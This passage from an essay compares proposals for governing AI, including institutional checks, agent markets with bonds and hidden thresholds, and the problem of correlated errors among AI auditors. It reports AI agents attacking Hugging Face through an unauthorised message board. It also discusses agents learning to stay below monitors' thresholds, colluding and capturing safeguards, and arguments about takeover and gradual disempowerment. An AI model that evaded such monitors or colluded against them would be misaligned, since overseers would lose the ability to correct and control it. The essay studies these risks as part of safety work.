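Evans and colleagues propose *institutional alignment*, controlling how AI systems behave through roles, rules and mutual checks as well as by training each one. The main training method for this has been reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated ones more likely. Evans and colleagues compare this method to a parent correcting a child and argue that it cannot scale to billions of agents.

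Their alternative resembles a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. Agents would have to follow the rules of their roles. Governments would also run AI systems with explicit values, such as transparency and due process, to check the systems that companies and other branches of government use. This idea comes from the checks and balances in the US Constitution. A labour department's AI might test a company's hiring software for bias, and a court's AI might review an executive-branch AI's risk assessments.

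The example of courts supports having rules, but it is a poor argument for worrying less about individuals. Clear roles won't save a court if every judge takes bribes, so legal systems also vet judges and remove bad ones. Evans and colleagues want as much effort to go into institutions as into agents, so they aren't against good training, but they say little about how to keep an AI auditor honest.

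The engineer Eric Drexler described an earlier version of the social picture in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected superhuman abilities to come from a growing collection of AI services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a chip. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could keep improving without any one system rewriting itself. No service would need broad goals of its own, and people could test each one separately. His expectation of services without broad goals has held up poorly, since companies now build agents that pursue a goal for many hours. His idea that AI would improve through research spread over many systems is closer to what laboratories do today.

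### Rules for a patchwork of agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites Drexler as a precursor and offers more concrete safeguards than the *Science* article. It argues that general intelligence may first appear as *patchwork AGI*, a network of agents none of which is generally intelligent alone. For a financial report, one agent might find company filings, another extract the figures, a third analyse them and a fourth combine the results. Businesses might prefer such a network to a single powerful model because specialist agents are cheaper.

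A network of agents might become generally intelligent without anyone noticing. To detect this, Tomašev and colleagues would look for tasks that groups routinely solve but no member can solve alone, and for lasting clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They think the change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduced a much better program for dividing up work.

Their main safeguard is a controlled market in which agents trade services. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) had explained that such markets may arise by design or by accident, and may be open to the human economy or sealed off from it. Tomašev and colleagues want people to design them and to monitor every opening. Their proposals include:

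- **Identity.** Every agent has an unforgeable identifier tied to a legal owner, even if another agent created it.
- **Bonds.** An agent deposits money before it takes on high-stakes work and loses the deposit if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence.
- **Circuit breakers.** As on a stock exchange, automatic rules slow or stop activity when it speeds up abnormally.
- **Capability caps.** If a group takes too much computing power, creates new agents too quickly or suddenly does much better on tests, the market isolates it and limits its resources.
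- **Secret triggers.** Overseers hide some of the thresholds, because agents could otherwise learn to stay just below them.

The size of the bond needed to deter cheating depends heavily on how often the overseer catches it. Suppose an agent earns $100 if its cheating goes unnoticed but earns nothing and forfeits its bond if caught, which happens with probability p. Cheating is no longer profitable on average once the bond reaches 100 × (1 − p)/p dollars. The bond must be about $11 if the overseer catches 90% of cheats, and $900 if it catches 10%. No bond deters an agent that doesn't care about money unless its owner can control it.

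Tomašev and colleagues point out other weaknesses. Safety checks make agents slower and more expensive, so unsafe competitors may win their customers. Agents could act too fast for human reviewers to keep up. The market also needs some central control, and a company or a powerful group of agents could capture it and switch the safeguards off. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) consider it an open question which institutions such markets need.

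Tomašev and colleagues think a network may be easier to govern than a single mind, because regulators can monitor messages between agents more easily than they can interpret a model's internal workings. This advantage exists only if people can read the messages and the messages reflect what the agents are doing. Adding layers of safeguards also achieves little if one flaw can defeat several of them at once.

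### Do AI systems catch one another's mistakes?

Checks and balances among people work partly because people have different interests, make different mistakes, are roughly equal in ability, and need one another. AI systems may not meet these conditions, especially if they are copies of one model.

Suppose two auditors each miss 10% of violations. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 1%. If the mistakes have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

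0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

At ρ = 0.25, this comes to 3.25%, more than three times as many.

That correlation is realistic. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models judge the same claims and found a correlation of 0.25 between their errors. It also tested *probes*, small classifiers that judge a claim from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Using probes reduced the share of false claims that both judges accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated, at 0.28.

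AI models' forecasting errors can be much more alike than people's. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By the formula for averaging forecasts, the three models together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, whereas three people would be worth 1.9 to 2.5.

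Improving models may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more errors, as did models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as their ability rose, and that harder questions did little to explain the trend. A model from a rival company is therefore a better auditor than a copy of the model being audited, but it is less independent than the difference in developer suggests.

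However, models that make the same errors don't necessarily have the same goals. Two models may get the same history question wrong and still differ over whether to report a fraud. An auditor with reliable records of what the other system did can also catch a violation it would otherwise have overlooked. These studies measure how similar models' judgements are, so they don't show whether one model would conceal another's violations.

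The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 give some evidence about how groups of AI agents behave. According to Imas and colleagues, the agents posted 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, built around false beliefs about how a cybersecurity test would be graded. The group spread a mistake that its members should have corrected. But no agent had the job of objecting, so the incident shows what can happen without institutions, a failure that Evans and colleagues want to prevent.

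Better rules can improve how agents work together. *Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations* found that the failures in 1,642 records of agent teams fit almost perfectly into categories of problems that every human organisation faces. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* describes a market in which agents bid for the chance to act and gain or lose virtual money according to what they contribute. Over time, the agents specialise. This supports the claim that organisation can make a group more capable, but it is weaker evidence for institutional alignment, because a market that rewards results gives no agent a reason to report another's misconduct.

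Equality and mutual need may be harder to preserve than variety. If AI research keeps speeding up, last year's auditor may be too weak to check this year's model. *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right* argues that people need markets and institutions because they can't merge or share their internal states, while AI systems might combine. Imas and colleagues likewise note that copies of a model can pass on their complete working state without loss.

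Better coordination could therefore weaken the checks, because agents that cooperate well can also collude well. In Imas and colleagues' model, supercooperative AI ends up in one giant firm in the largest markets. If all the agents in that firm ran on one model, the social route would lead to something much like a single mind. Developers could resist this by keeping systems apart, for example with the barriers between markets that Tomašev and colleagues suggest. But if combined systems perform better, competition will push developers to remove the barriers.

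### Danger without a single mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superhuman system would be dangerous whatever its internal structure. In their view, nobody knows how to train an AI to have exactly the goals its developers intend, and almost any goal gives a powerful planner reasons to acquire resources and avoid interference. The argument applies to a million agents as much as to one, just as an army can conquer a country without being a single mind.

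A defender of the social claim could reply that a society has internal conflicts, so people could ally with some AI systems against others. That works only while those systems gain more from helping people than from making a deal with their rivals. European powers in the nineteenth century, for example, were competitors but still agreed on how to divide Africa. But Yudkowsky and Soares's argument holds only if the group can act effectively towards goals that conflict with ours. Today's agents often fail to coordinate even when they are trying to, so the argument is stronger for much more capable systems than for present swarms.

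*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a danger that could arise without hostile AI or a sudden leap in capabilities. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions can keep functioning while people lose influence over them. The accounting office at Umma ran well by its own standards while the foreman Lu-Šara fell deeper into debt. A society of AI systems could similarly be highly intelligent as a whole while leaving everyone worse off.

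Imas and colleagues' model shows how ordinary competition could begin this process. When AI only matches the average person working alone, specialists' wages fall from 4.15 to 2.90 units, though everyone keeps a job. In another version where people need a higher wage to take a job, employment drops from twelve specialists to zero when AI coordination reaches about 0.85. These results are illustrations, not forecasts, but they show that people's bargaining power could shrink slowly and then disappear suddenly.

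*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. People who saw this happening might well stop it. They would have to act early, though, because losing influence would also make them less able to resist. Evans and colleagues say that humans will remain in the institutions alongside agents, but don't explain what would keep people there once agents did the work better. Laws could reserve some roles for people, as they already reserve voting and jury service for citizens.

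### Limits on the largest training runs

According to Evans and colleagues, expecting a single mind leads to policies against a technology "that may never exist". That is not enough reason to reject the policies, since even a small chance of catastrophe can justify precautions. Many of them would also affect collectives, because the agents in a swarm run on a model that someone had to train. The swarm that solved the Navier–Stokes problem relied on a new and much stronger model.

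Both views support several of the same measures. Developers would test each model before it joined a group, keep records that agents can't alter, and make sure a stop order reached every copy and subtask. Tomašev and colleagues consider research on the safety of groups essential whether general intelligence arrives as a patchwork of agents or as a single system. A laboratory that automates its own research has to both test the new model and monitor the group of agents building it.

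On the single-system view, a cap on the computing power of any one training run would slow the most dangerous step. If the collective view is right, however, developers could get round the cap by connecting more agents that run on permitted models, and the cap might encourage them to do so. A limit on the total number of chips would slow both approaches, since agents also need chips. Yudkowsky and Soares favour this kind of limit and suggest international monitoring of anyone who has more than about eight of the most advanced chips of 2024.

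If intelligence grows through organisation, as the social claim holds, then research on how agents cooperate also makes AI more powerful and may need limits of its own. Tomašev and colleagues accept something close to this when they propose capability caps for groups. Evans and colleagues call for richer social systems but don't discuss whether anyone should limit the growth of those systems.

The views conflict most sharply over how many developers there should be. If the danger is a single runaway system, having fewer laboratories is safer because they are easier to inspect and have less reason to race. But concentrating development removes independent auditors, which matters if safety depends on AI systems checking one another. Governments could try to address both concerns by licensing a few laboratories to train the largest models and requiring them to use auditing systems built by other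 developers. The evidence on correlated errors suggests that those systems would need different training data and access to the laboratories' records, since a different owner alone adds little independence.
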